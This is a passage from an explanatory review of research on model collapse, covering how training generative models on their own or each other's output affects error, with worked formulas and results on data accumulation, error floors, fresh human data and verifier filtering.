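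A loop can also contain more than one model, which is closer to a web full of text from competing companies. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) noted that few researchers had studied the long-term effects of such exchanges. In the language experiment with OPT-125m and GPT-2, the researchers divided the same amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model. After each generation, they mixed the output of all the copies and divided it among them again.

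The single model did best at first, because it learned from all the real text. For OPT-125m, it lost this advantage by the fourth generation. The group of 16 started badly but improved over time, and the group of four had the best average over all ten generations. The researchers think the copies helped to correct each other, since one copy could still learn from text that held nothing new for another. Each copy in a larger group also trained on less synthetic text, which may have protected it as well. A loop of one model may therefore show more damage than would occur when several different models learn from each other's output.

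## Whether the original data are kept or replaced

In a closed loop, the developer adds model output at every generation and discards all the earlier training data. Either step could cause the damage. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by training series of models in two ways. Under replacement, each generation learned only from the previous generation's output. Under accumulation, each generation learned from the original data and the output of every earlier generation.

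### Stories, molecules and faces

For their language experiment, the researchers used TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of short stories for very young readers. They trained small versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 from scratch and had each model write a new collection as large as the original. They then trained the next model from scratch, either on the new collection alone or on the original stories plus all the collections generated so far. The *Nature* experiment had only fine-tuned an existing model.

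The table shows some of their results, converted to perplexity on real stories. Generation 1 is the model trained only on the original stories. GPT-2 and Llama 2 split text into tokens differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, replacement | Generation 10, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
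| The same, sampling at a temperature of 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 | about 19,000 |
| The same as the first row, with a fifth of the stories | 12.9 | 9.8 | 24.8 | 41.3 |
| Llama 2, about 125 million parameters | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 | not tested |

When synthetic data replaced the original stories, every model got worse, and by the eighth generation the larger Llama model's output included the phrase "Grandma's possibilitant". When synthetic data accumulated alongside the original stories, every model got slightly better. The difference was greatest at the low sampling temperature, which did severe damage under replacement but almost no harm under accumulation.

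To test whether accumulation did better only because its datasets were larger, the researchers also ran a version of replacement in which the synthetic dataset grew at the same rate as the accumulated one. At generation 4, the small GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.8, better than the 10.9 under ordinary replacement but still much worse than its initial 6.2. The extra synthetic text therefore did not make up for the missing original data.

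Accumulating synthetic stories did no visible damage, but most or all of the improvement may have come from extra training, because a model that trains on four collections also takes four times as many training steps. With a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered perplexity from 12.9 to 9.8 by generation 4, but three passes over the same original stories, with no synthetic text, lowered it to 7.3. One pass over the full set of originals gave 6.2.

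The experiment also provides little evidence about the loss of rare knowledge. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories in deliberately simple language, so there were few unusual facts to lose. The researchers measured average error and followed the text models trained on accumulating data for only about five generations.

A diffusion model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules showed a similar contrast. The experiment started with 40,000 shapes and ran for eight generations. When synthetic shapes replaced the earlier data, the error jumped in the first model trained on them and then rose little further. The error stayed roughly constant when the synthetic shapes were added to the earlier data instead.

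Image autoencoders were the exception. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the picture from it. Feeding it random numbers produces new pictures. The researchers trained theirs on about 200,000 photographs of faces. Under replacement, the error rose quickly until the model produced only one face. Under accumulation, the error still rose, but much more slowly. The generated faces still differed in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear.

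When the researchers gave the autoencoder a real photograph of someone wearing glasses, it still reconstructed the glasses accurately. The researchers suggest that the model could represent such details but included them less often in the faces it generated unprompted. A user who asks for a random face would see the same result as if the model had lost that ability, but a developer would find this problem easier to fix.

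Gerstgrasser and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which image models deteriorated fast even though data accumulated. That experiment used a different design and a much smaller dataset, and the collapse seemed to occur only when each generation added twice as much synthetic data as the whole collection already held. At that rate, real images make up a third of the data after one round and less than 1% after five. Nobody had fully explained the discrepancy, but keeping the original data may not be enough if the additions are very large.

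### Why the error stops growing

Linear regression, one of the simplest models in statistics, shows why keeping the original data makes such a difference. Dohmatob and colleagues analyzed what happens when new data replace the original, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended the analysis to the case where the data accumulate.

Suppose a model predicts the price of a house from d measurements, such as floor area and distance from a station. It multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. Real prices follow this rule with the true weights w*, plus random noise with variance s². The developer finds the weights ŵ₁ that best fit the measurements and prices of T houses. This first model then produces new prices for the same houses, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the developer fits the next model.

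Because of the noise, the fitted weights are never exactly right. Write eᵢ for the error that the noise in batch i would cause on its own. The first model has the weights

ŵ₁ = w* + e₁

Under replacement, the second model sees only prices that follow ŵ₁, so it treats the first model's error as part of the truth and adds one of its own. After n generations,

ŵₙ = w* + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

The errors are independent and average zero, so they are as likely to cancel as to reinforce each other, and their expected squares simply add up. If the measurements follow independent standard bell curves and T is at least d + 2, the expected square of each error is

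s²d / (T − d − 1)

This grows with the noise and with the number of weights, and shrinks as the number of houses increases. It is also the first model's test error, here meaning the expected squared gap between its predictions for new houses and those of the true rule. Since n such errors add up,

test error under replacement = s²d / (T − d − 1) × n

Under accumulation, the developer fits generation n to n batches. The n − 1 older batches would on their own give the previous weights, ŵₙ₋₁, because the previous model was fitted to exactly those batches. The newest batch would on its own give ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ. All the batches contain the same houses, so the fit to all of them is an average in which the newest batch counts for 1/n:

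ŵₙ = ((n − 1)/n) · ŵₙ₋₁ + (1/n) · (ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ) = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

Each new error therefore enters at 1/n of its size, and its expected square at 1/n². Adding these up gives

test error under accumulation = s²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow, even though the real data make up only 1/n of the total, a share that shrinks towards zero.

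In an intermediate case, like the control in the TinyStories experiment, generation n trains on n batches that all come from the previous model. The larger dataset makes the expected square of the new error n times smaller, but each error still enters in full. The sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows without limit but slowly, roughly like the logarithm of n.

With s² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, the common factor is 10/100 = 0.1, and the three cases give these test errors:

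| Generation | Replacement | Growing but purely synthetic data | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.293 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.519 | 0.163 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.749 | 0.164 |

The ceiling for accumulation is 0.164, so accumulation limits the harm but doesn't remove it. Synthetic data never help in this model. A developer who ignored the synthetic prices would stay at 0.1, and one who had ten batches of real prices would reach about 0.01.

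Dey and Donoho (2024) proved in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* that the same ceiling applies to a large family of statistical models, including logistic regression, which predicts categories instead of numbers. When data accumulate, a model of any generation is at least as accurate as one trained on about 61% of the original data alone. When data are replaced, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, as in linear regression.

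Their proof requires a very large dataset and a model of the right general form for the data. A neural language model only partly fits this description. Its last layer works like logistic regression, as Dey and Donoho point out, but its inputs come from many earlier layers, which also change during training. The ceiling of 1.64 is therefore a reason to expect limited damage in language models, but the exact figure can't be relied on for them.

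The calculation also assumes that the errors are random. Suppose instead that every model's output leans slightly in the same direction, by an amount b, as it would if the developer always favoured typical text. Under replacement, the weights have moved by 9b after ten generations and 99b after 100. Under accumulation, they move by b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is 1.9b after ten generations and 4.2b after 100. Keeping the data greatly slows the drift but doesn't limit how far it can go. This could be one reason the autoencoders' error kept rising slowly. Because the drift has no limit, the ceiling also doesn't protect against people who keep adding material designed to push a model one way.

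### When the training budget stays the same

When data accumulate, the hundredth model trains on a hundred times as much data as the first. Developers' computing power may not grow as fast as the supply of machine-made text, so Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, tested a version in which all the data are kept but each model trains only on a random sample of fixed size.

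They began by repeating three of the settings in which Shumailov and colleagues had shown collapse, this time with full accumulation. One was the bell-curve loop. When the new numbers join the old ones instead of replacing them, the variance no longer shrinks to zero, and its expected value settles at

σ₀² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

where σ₀² is the original variance and n the number of new data points in each generation. For n = 100, this is about 98% of the original. The curve's centre ends up only about an eighth of a standard deviation from where it started.

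Kazdan and colleagues also tested the fine-tuning of language models. They used Google's Gemma 2 in three sizes, the largest with 27 billion parameters, over 200 times as many as the model in the *Nature* experiment. They started with about 12,500 examples of how to follow instructions. Replacing the data made all three sizes worse, while accumulating data kept the error stable. Size alone evidently doesn't protect a model from getting worse when it trains only on its own output, at least in fine-tuning.

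The remaining setting used a simple method that estimates the shape of a cloud of points by placing a small bump on each one. Accumulating data sometimes gave a lower error than using the real data alone, because the synthetic points filled gaps between the real ones. But with the method's standard settings, the error could also grow without limit, though very slowly. The researchers had to choose the width of the bumps carefully to prevent this.

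They then fixed the sample size and tested five settings: these three, linear regression, and language models trained from scratch on TinyStories. In all five, the error was higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. Kazdan and colleagues conclude that fixing the sample size worsens performance somewhat but does not bring back collapse.

Dey and Donoho were less sure that the error levels off. They simulated a million runs of a simple estimation problem for 100 generations and could not tell whether the error under a fixed budget had settled or was still rising very slowly. For the simplest case, estimating an average from large samples, the method used above for regression shows that the squared error levels off at about 2.9 times that of the first model, compared with 1.64 times under full accumulation. Sampling at random adds error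 at each generation, but the growing collection dilutes it along with the other errors.

A fixed budget matters more for rare material. If the collection grows by one equal batch per generation, a document from the original batch has only a 10% chance of being in the tenth model's sample. A fact found only in that document will usually be missing from the tenth model. But unlike in a closed loop, the document stays in the collection, so the eleventh model's sample may include it.

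Random sampling is also a pessimistic assumption, because a developer on a fixed budget would choose the best text available, and could include all the oldest data and sample only from the rest.

Developers' actual practice is harder to establish. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed published descriptions of several model families in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of web pages, and GPT-3 on an enlarged version of WebText along with books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, an open archive of the web. Microsoft reused its code and synthetic textbooks from one Phi model to the next. Vu and colleagues conclude that accumulation with sampling is the closest match to practice. Their evidence on specific datasets stops in 2023, because companies have since published much less about their training data. Still, a company would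 have little reason to delete good text it already has.

### Models that learn from each other

Vu and colleagues also studied several developers whose models are trained on each other's output. Each developer has some private data and, at every update, trains its model on a mixture of its original data and a shared pool of new text from all the models.

In their experiment, they fine-tuned three copies of OPT-350m, one on physics, chemistry and biology questions, one on primary-school science, and one on primary-school mathematics. They ran 15 generations with 12,500 examples in each. When half the training data came from the shared pool, the models improved at each other's subjects. In one case, a model's error on another's questions fell from around 3 to around 2, as low as that of the model fine-tuned on those questions. In effect, private data had leaked from one developer to another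 through the text their models produced.

In the theory, the error settles at a finite level under suitable conditions, as long as each developer keeps using a fixed share of its original data. The predicted error rises as that share falls towards zero, and the experiment gave similar results. An attacker who floods the web with the output of good models may help a developer whose own data are weak on some subject. But the models also became more alike, which could spread one company's errors or opinions to all the others.

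The experiment is small. The researchers also prompted each model with real questions from its own dataset, which kept the output on useful subjects. The other models might have learned less from unprompted or careless text.

Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, asked which models collapse when each learns from only some of the others. They draw this as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's output. A source is stable if it never changes, like a fixed body of human data or a model its developer no longer updates. An updating model is unstable if no chain of arrows leads to it from any stable source. Under their assumptions, a model collapses if and only if it is unstable or a chain of arrows leads to it from an unstable model.

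By collapse they mean

lim sup (t → ∞) rₜ / rₜ* = ∞

where rₜ is the model's error after t rounds of training and rₜ* is the error it would have had with the same amount of real data. This is a demanding baseline. In the house-price example, the accumulating model is already about 15 times worse than this at generation 10, and the ratio goes on rising as the dataset grows, even though the error itself has nearly stopped.

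One of their examples seems to contradict the evidence that real data protect a model from collapse. Three models train only on one another's output, and a fourth trains on a mixture of human data and the output of one of the three. The fourth collapses too, even if human data make up 99% of the mixture. The human data limit its other errors, but a fixed share of its training data still comes from a model whose output gets worse without bound.

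The theorem does not specify how soon this happens, and the regression example suggests that it can take a very long time. A model that draws a share a of its data from a source inherits about a² times the source's squared error. If the source is in a closed loop and its squared error grows by 0.1 per generation, a model that draws 10% of its data from it inherits about 0.001 more per generation. The source then needs about 100 generations to add 0.1, which is the error the first model started with. At a share of 1%, it needs about 10,000.

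An unstable source is also hard to find in practice. A model that has never seen human text is still stable if it learns from another model that regularly trains on human text. The danger comes from a group of models that repeatedly update only from each other, with no fixed data. Developers who keep using their archives do not form such a group. Wu and colleagues still advise them to be selective about the synthetic data they use, because adding a single connection to a network can turn a stable source into an unstable one and make every model that depends on it collapse.

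In principle, an attacker could run a closed loop privately and publish its output, which would count as an unstable source. But the attack would work only if the developer kept accepting the same share of that output in every new corpus as it degraded into gibberish. An attacker who could get gibberish past the filters wouldn't need the loop, because they could publish gibberish from the start.

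### What an attacker can add and cannot delete

People who fill the web with synthetic text add to the original data without replacing it. They cannot delete a developer's archive, and anyone can download old collections from Common Crawl. The most dramatic results on model collapse come from replacing the original data, so they do not apply here.

A court or legislature could order companies to delete data they had no right to use, which an attacker can't do. A company might also lose its licence to some of its best sources. Either would do more harm than a large amount of junk data, but the harm would come from losing data rather than from training models on their own output.

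An archive goes out of date, though, and text from 2022 contains nothing about a programming language released in 2026 or a war that began last month. For new subjects there may be no clean original batch to keep, because human and synthetic text about them appear at the same time. The theory assumes that the first batch is real. If it isn't, whatever the model learns from that batch replaces w* in the calculation, and accumulation keeps the model close to that instead.

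Keeping all earlier data protects against gradual collapse, but it can also make a successful poisoning last longer. Planted text that survives filtering once can enter the archive and reach every later model until someone finds and removes it.

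## What a given share of synthetic data costs

Two theoretical results about mixing synthetic and real data seem to conflict, but both can be true because they concern different models and different kinds of failure. Ott reports a proof that a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can halt a model's progress. According to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), a single data point from the outside world prevents collapse "in all cases".

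### When synthetic data leave out rare cases

Developers plan new models using scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its data, size or computing power grows. Typically, each doubling of the data cuts the error by about the same percentage. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) worked out how synthetic data affects these laws.

The analysis starts with a model that can only memorise. Each question has one right answer, and the model answers correctly if the question was in its training data. The i-th most common question comes up with a probability proportional to 1/i^β, where β is greater than 1, so a few questions are very common and most are rare. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern.

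A generator trained on such data leaves out the rarest questions, either because its own sample missed them or because its settings favour probable output. If it covers only the k most common ones, a model trained on T of its examples has

test error ≈ T^(1/β − 1) + k^(1 − β)

apart from constant factors. More data shrink the first term but not the second. With β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, the error falls until T reaches about 32,000 and then stays at a few per cent, however many more synthetic examples the developer adds.

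Adding real data makes the error start falling again. If a share r of the examples is real, this happens once T reaches about k^β/r, which is 320,000 for a real share of 10% and 1.6 million for 2%. From then on, the error is about what training on the real examples alone would give. The synthetic examples no longer help, but in this model they do no harm beyond the computation needed to process them.

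Earlier on, synthetic data can even help. A developer with only 1,000 real examples could reduce the error from about 0.1 to about 0.03 by adding this generator's output. If the generator has gaps only because its training sample was limited, k^β is roughly the number of real examples it was trained on, so its output helps a developer who has fewer real examples than that.

A developer can also buy real data to fill the gap, but that data has to start just beyond rank k, where the most common missing questions are. If it starts at rank 2k, the error still stalls at about the same level.

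The stall ends in this model because the synthetic answers, though incomplete, are never wrong. But a sentence in ordinary text can continue in many ways, and the model has to learn how likely each one is. A model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic text learns the probabilities of the mixture, so some error remains however much data it gets. Dohmatob and colleagues expect only a weaker recovery in that case.

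In their largest test, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 2.2 million passages of Wikipedia text and had it rewrite the end of each passage. Models trained on these rewritten endings gained less from extra data than models trained on the originals, and the second round of synthetic text was much less useful than the first. Mixing in a random 2% of the original data greatly reduced the damage, and the error curve had roughly the predicted shape.

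### A floor that more data cannot lower

Synthetic data can also be wrong. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied this with linear regression, the method in the earlier house-price example. Real prices follow the true weights, while synthetic prices follow slightly different ones. The developer fits a single set of weights to both, which gives roughly an average of the two rules. If r is again the real share, the fitted rule is off by a fraction 1 − r of the gap between them. With a large dataset,

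test error ≈ s²d/T + (1 − r)²c²

Here s² is the variance of the noise, d the number of weights and T the total number of examples. The quantity c² measures the quality of the synthetic data as the average squared difference between the prices the two rules predict. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second is a floor that stays the same as long as r and c² do.

Dohmatob and colleagues call this *strong model collapse*. Under their definition, a model has collapsed if larger and larger training sets stop improving it, even if it is no worse than its predecessor and doesn't produce gibberish.

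In the formula, any constant share of synthetic data above zero produces a floor, so 0.1% is not a threshold. The first version of the paper gives 1% as its example of a small share. The height of the floor depends on the square of the share, so small shares leave very low floors. The table assumes s² = 1 and c² = 1, so the synthetic rule's errors are as large as the noise in the real prices.

| Synthetic share | Floor | Examples per weight before the random error is that low |
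|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

A share of 0.1% eventually stops progress, but only once the error is about a millionth of the noise. If an attacker managed to fill a tenth of the corpus, the error would not fall below 1% of c². Making the text more wrong would help the attacker, since data with ten times the gap need only a tenth of the share to produce the same floor, but such data would also be easier to spot.

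Dohmatob and colleagues count any data whose distribution differs from that of the real data as synthetic. By that definition, outdated or badly translated human text is also synthetic, and every large web corpus has contained some. Language models have still improved enormously, so we can learn little from the existence of an error floor unless someone can measure how high it is.

Their experiments don't settle that. When they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, mixing in synthetic labels slowed the improvement and then stopped it. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and a collection of simple stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text delayed the gains from more data. The researchers expected the gains to eventually stop or become very small, but they had not observed this.

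They also found that poor synthetic data can harm larger models more than smaller ones, though the theory predicts that this reverses once a model has more parameters than training examples.

A later study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), reports a "significant gap" between these forecasts and what developers have achieved. It found that web text rephrased by a model could bring substantial benefits when mixed with natural text in the right proportion. Textbook-style synthetic text often made models worse, even when mixed with a large share of natural text. So the share of synthetic text alone doesn't predict how much it will harm a model. In the regression formula, rephrased text probably has a much smaller c². The study covers only one round of training, so it can't rule out damage that builds up over several rounds.

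### When fresh human data keep arriving

The floor stays in place only if the synthetic data never improve. But people keep writing, and a model trained on their new text may produce better synthetic text for the next model. Wang, Niu and Li (2026) analysed this case, which they call contaminated recursive training, in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* In each round, the developer adds a batch in which a share r is fresh real data and the rest is the latest model's output, then trains the next model on all the batches so far.

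They prove that, after t rounds, the distance between the model's distribution and the real one is at most proportional to

t^(−min(p, r))

where p describes how fast the model would learn from clean data. In many simple problems p is 1/2, which means that four times as much data halves the error. If r is greater than p, contamination doesn't change this rate. If r is smaller, the real share sets the pace, and at r = p there is a slight extra delay. For any r above zero, the model eventually gets as close to the real distribution as you like.

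The distance can take a very long time to shrink. By the formula, halving it takes 16 times as many rounds when 25% of the data is real, about 1,000 times as many at 10%, and about 10³⁰ times as many at 1%. Progress could be faster, because the theorem only sets an upper limit on the error.

In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) calculated the error for a developer who estimates an average and gives every example the same weight. The squared error falls in proportion to 1/t if more than half of each new batch is real, and to 1/t^(2r) if less than half is. Taking the square root gives the formula of Wang and colleagues with p = 1/2. The two papers agree on the rate, though one presents it as a reassurance and the other as a limitation of standard training. Amin and colleagues add that, when most of the new data are synthetic, the developer can do better by giving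 extra weight to the original batch.

They also describe a task in which learning stalls for good. A model has to answer yes or no, and one type of case occurs only once in n examples on average. The first batch contains n real examples and has a fair chance of missing this case, which leaves the model to guess. If it guesses wrong, its wrong answers enter the later batches alongside correct ones. The next model goes with the majority. When the real share is below half, the wrong answers may stay ahead forever, and the average error never falls below

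(1 − 2r)/(8n)

With n = 100 and a real share of 10%, this is 0.1%. A general test would hardly detect it, but it means the model can stay wrong about a rare case forever, even though correct answers keep arriving.

This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who prove convergence for any share of real data above zero. The results differ because their proof requires a method that can learn a mixture of real and synthetic data as it is, for example by reporting that 60% of the answers are yes. A model that can only output yes or no discards the minority answers, and with them the correct answers that would gradually have changed the balance. A language model assigns probabilities, which brings it closer to the kind of method the proof requires, but software that always picks the most probable token also discards the minority.

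Amin and colleagues prove that other methods would converge even when most of the data are synthetic. One method compares each new answer with the one the previous model would have given. If they differ, the new answer must be real, so the developer knows which examples to learn from. The method assumes all the synthetic data come from the developer's own previous model, which would not be true of a web full of other companies' output. The proof also does not account for the computation required.

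In 2,000-round simulations with simple statistical models and a small neural network, Wang and colleagues found rates broadly in line with their formula. They also fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. Without real data, its output lost nearly all its variety. When 10% of each round's data were real, most of the variety survived and the model kept improving at predicting real text.

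The experiment doesn't show that the formula holds for language models. The researchers didn't measure a rate of convergence, and they kept updating one model instead of retraining on the whole collection. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't directly cover the standard way of training language models.

In their theory, if the supposedly real data are slanted in the same way in every round, the model converges to the slanted version, but the effect disappears if the slant fades quickly enough. An attacker whose text passes for human writing would therefore have to keep supplying it for as long as the developer kept collecting text.

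### How much real data prevents collapse

The claim about one data point comes from *Lost in Retraining* by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), which *Physical Review Letters* published in 2026 with an additional author. The paper covers exponential families, a large class of standard statistical models that includes the bell curve. In each round, the current model produces M data points, the developer adds m new ones from the real world and fits the next model only to these, without keeping data from earlier rounds.

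Without real data, and with maximum-likelihood fitting, the model collapses to a narrow range of outputs. With real data, its parameters θ can keep fluctuating without collapsing. In the long run, the probability of finding them at a particular value is proportional to

exp(−2m · D(q, θ))

where D(q, θ) measures how far the model is from the real distribution q. The number of synthetic points, M, doesn't appear. This is the surprising part of the result: a single real point can prevent collapse even among a billion synthetic ones.

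But the developer needs a new real point in every round, and one per round is only enough to prevent total collapse. For the average of a bell curve whose width is known, the formula gives a typical squared error equal to that of an estimate from 2m real points. With one new real point per round (m = 1), the model's estimate is about as accurate as one made from two real points.

The result is worse for a model that only counts words. If the developer adds one real word per round, the formula implies about a one in three chance that two words drawn from the model's output are the same, compared with roughly one in a hundred in ordinary English. The output would consist mostly of a few words, and the set of common words would slowly change.

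Jangjoo and colleagues are more careful than the press release, writing that the effect of outside data depends on the model and the data's source. Fitting methods that keep parameters from reaching extreme values can also prevent collapse, as Marsili explains in an article by Foffano from Marsili's institute, which shares the paper's title, *Lost in Retraining*. In one of the paper's examples, though, such a method failed and only outside data helped. The simulations used very small models. King's College London mentions similar evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, but the team has not yet tested larger models.

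Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, set a much stricter standard. They want the whole distribution to stay close to a stable state. Their model is a list of possible outputs with a probability for each, and human and synthetic data both accumulate. If training is accurate, their theorem guarantees stability when the number of human examples per synthetic example is greater than

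2/(τ · δ · δ′)

Here τ is the sampling temperature, δ the probability of the rarest output in the human data, and δ′ the probability of the rarest output in the stable state. For a fair coin and τ = 1, this is more than eight human examples for every synthetic one. If the rarest output has a probability of one in 1,000, the ratio is more than two million to one.

These numbers are enough to guarantee stability, but a loop may be stable with far less. At a temperature of 1 and with perfect training, the paper's equation leads back to the human distribution for any positive share of human data. The threshold isn't necessarily the minimum that developers need, although Marchi and colleagues describe it as one.

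Their claim that developers need more human data than earlier work implied comes from measuring the distance between a model and the truth differently. The earlier bound used Euclidean distance, which becomes tiny when there are many possible outputs. If two models each produce a different half of 50,000 possible outputs, all equally likely, the Euclidean distance between them is just 0.009, even though they have no outputs in common. A guarantee that a model stays within 0.01 of the truth would therefore be nearly worthless. The measure that Marchi and colleagues use gives such models the greatest possible distance, however many outputs there are.

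Lower temperatures do create a threshold. For a fair coin, their equation implies that the loop stays fair only if the human share is greater than 1 − τ. At a temperature of 0.8, that is 20%. At 0.5, it is 50%, and with a human share of only 20% the model ends up producing one side about 89% of the time. As in the earlier bell-curve loop, more data of the same kind would not correct this.

### Which disagreements are real

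In the table, r is the real share of the data, either in the whole dataset or in each new batch.

| Work | Model | What stays fixed | What counts as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dohmatob and colleagues, *A Tale of Tails* | Memorises answers | r, and the k questions that the synthetic data cover | More data stop helping | A stall that ends at about k^β/r examples |
| Dohmatob and colleagues, *Strong Model Collapse* | Linear regression and simplified networks | r, and the quality c² of the synthetic data | More data stop helping | A permanent floor at (1 − r)²c² |
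| Wang and colleagues | Any method that can learn mixtures at rate p | r in each new batch; all data kept | The model never reaches the real distribution | Error at most proportional to t^(−min(p, r)) |
| Amin and colleagues | Averages and yes-or-no classifiers | r in each new batch; all data kept | Error never reaches zero | Averages slow down below r = 1/2; classifiers can stall |
| Jangjoo and colleagues | Exponential families | m new real points per round; old data discarded | Variety disappears | m = 1 can be enough |
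| Marchi and colleagues | A list of output probabilities | Ratio of human to synthetic data; all data kept | The model strays from a stable state | Stability guaranteed above 2/(τδδ′) |

The 0.1% and one-data-point results differ mostly because the papers define collapse differently. A loop that receives one real point per round keeps some variety, so Jangjoo and colleagues would say it hasn't collapsed. But adding more synthetic data never makes it more accurate, which is what Dohmatob and colleagues mean by strong collapse.

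In the regression model, error has a permanent floor because the synthetic data are assumed to be equally bad however much the developer collects. In contaminated recursive training, error converges steadily because each model is a little better than the last, so the gap c² shrinks towards zero.

It isn't yet known which assumption fits the web better. Newer models write better text than older ones, but old output stays online. Companies also deliberately train chatbots to be polite, clear and cautious, so their output differs from ordinary human writing in ways that greater ability wouldn't remove. If that difference persists, models trained on web text will face the kind of floor that Dohmatob and colleagues describe, and nobody has measured how high it would be for a leading model.

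### A worked example with a fixed store of real text

Suppose a developer has 100 million human documents and can't get any more. In each round, the developer adds 100 million documents written by the latest model, keeps everything, and trains a new model on the whole collection. Human documents make up 50% of the collection after one round, 10% after nine and 1% after 99.

Under the memorising model, the error should stall immediately, because the first model's output contains only what it learned from the store. If a stronger model from another company wrote the documents instead, the error would fall for a while and then stall at the limit of what that model had learned. Neither case leads to collapse, because the store remains in the collection and the synthetic answers are correct.

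The regression model predicts a decline if the documents come from an outside model with a constant gap c². The floor rises from 0.25c² after one round to 0.81c² after nine and 0.98c² after 99, but never exceeds c². The developer's model gradually turns into a copy of the outside model, so users may barely notice the decline unless the outside model is bad.

When the developer's own models write the documents, the squared error in the calculation for averages again rises to at most about 1.64 times its initial value. The yes-or-no classifier does worse on rare cases. If the store lacks a case and the first model gets it wrong, every later model repeats the mistake.

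Wang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here, because new batches contain no human documents (r = 0). The developer could restore the guarantee by finding about 11 million new human documents per round, roughly a tenth of each batch. Progress would then be certain in theory, but it could be very slow. The result on one data point doesn't apply either, because it concerns loops that discard old data and receive new real data.

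Only the models that favour some outputs over others predict outright collapse. Marchi and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, without fresh human data, such a loop will very probably end up either repeating a few outputs or choosing among all of them at random. By contrast, the guarantee in *When Models Don't Collapse* can still apply if the batches are large enough, and the required size grows very slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. This guarantee assumes that the models' output is a faithful sample of what they have learned. A low temperature breaks that assumption, though the resulting drift is slow in a growing collection.

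## Whether outputs are selected before they are reused

Most of the experiments on closed loops and mixtures trained new models on whatever the old ones produced. Developers who use synthetic data on purpose usually produce more than they need, check it, and train only on what passes. A model trained this way can outperform the one that generated its data.

The improvement comes from the verifier, which is any check that decides which outputs to keep. A model's raw output contains what the model has already learned, plus some new errors, and the verifier adds information from outside the model. A computer can run a program the model has written and see whether it works. Proof-checking software can confirm each step of a mathematical proof. The result of a game shows who won, and people can say which of two answers they prefer. Recognising a good output is often much easier than producing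 one.

Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly, and a checker passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are right, and the checker keeps 285 of them. It also keeps 35 of the 700 wrong ones, so 285 of the 320 answers kept, or about 89%, are right. The next model therefore learns from much better answers than the first one usually gives. The developer has paid to generate 680 answers that were discarded, but has needed no new human text.

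### How good the checker has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how reliable a checker must be when a model sorts items into two classes. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are wrong, φ the chance that the checker keeps a right answer, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the kept data if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, or in other words if

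p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

They prove that, with unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept answers reaches the best possible accuracy if p is below this limit and learns the exact opposite of the truth if p is above it.

Without a checker, ψ equals φ and the limit is 50%. With the checker in the example, the limit is 95%, so the generator's output would still be useful if almost 19 in 20 of its answers were wrong. The limit depends only on the ratio of ψ to φ. A checker that throws away most of the right answers still helps if it throws away a larger share of the wrong ones, though the developer then has to generate more answers.

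This all-or-nothing result doesn't fit language models exactly, since a model that learns probabilities may go on giving some of the wrong answers.

Feng and colleagues also trained a model on 200,000 examples of a small mathematical task, calculating the eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix (five numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space). They counted an answer as right if it was within 1% of the truth. The model's first answer was right 20% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was right 60% of the time. But the candidate it rated most probable was right only 19% of the time, so the model often produced a right answer that it couldn't pick out.

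They then trained new models on its answers. Without a checker, even 10 million synthetic examples, 50 times the size of the original dataset, produced a worse model than the original. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. To imitate weaker checkers, the researchers let through a random share of the wrong answers. The new model overtook the original when the limit in the formula was about 65%, which means the checker could let through about half of the wrong answers and still be worth using.

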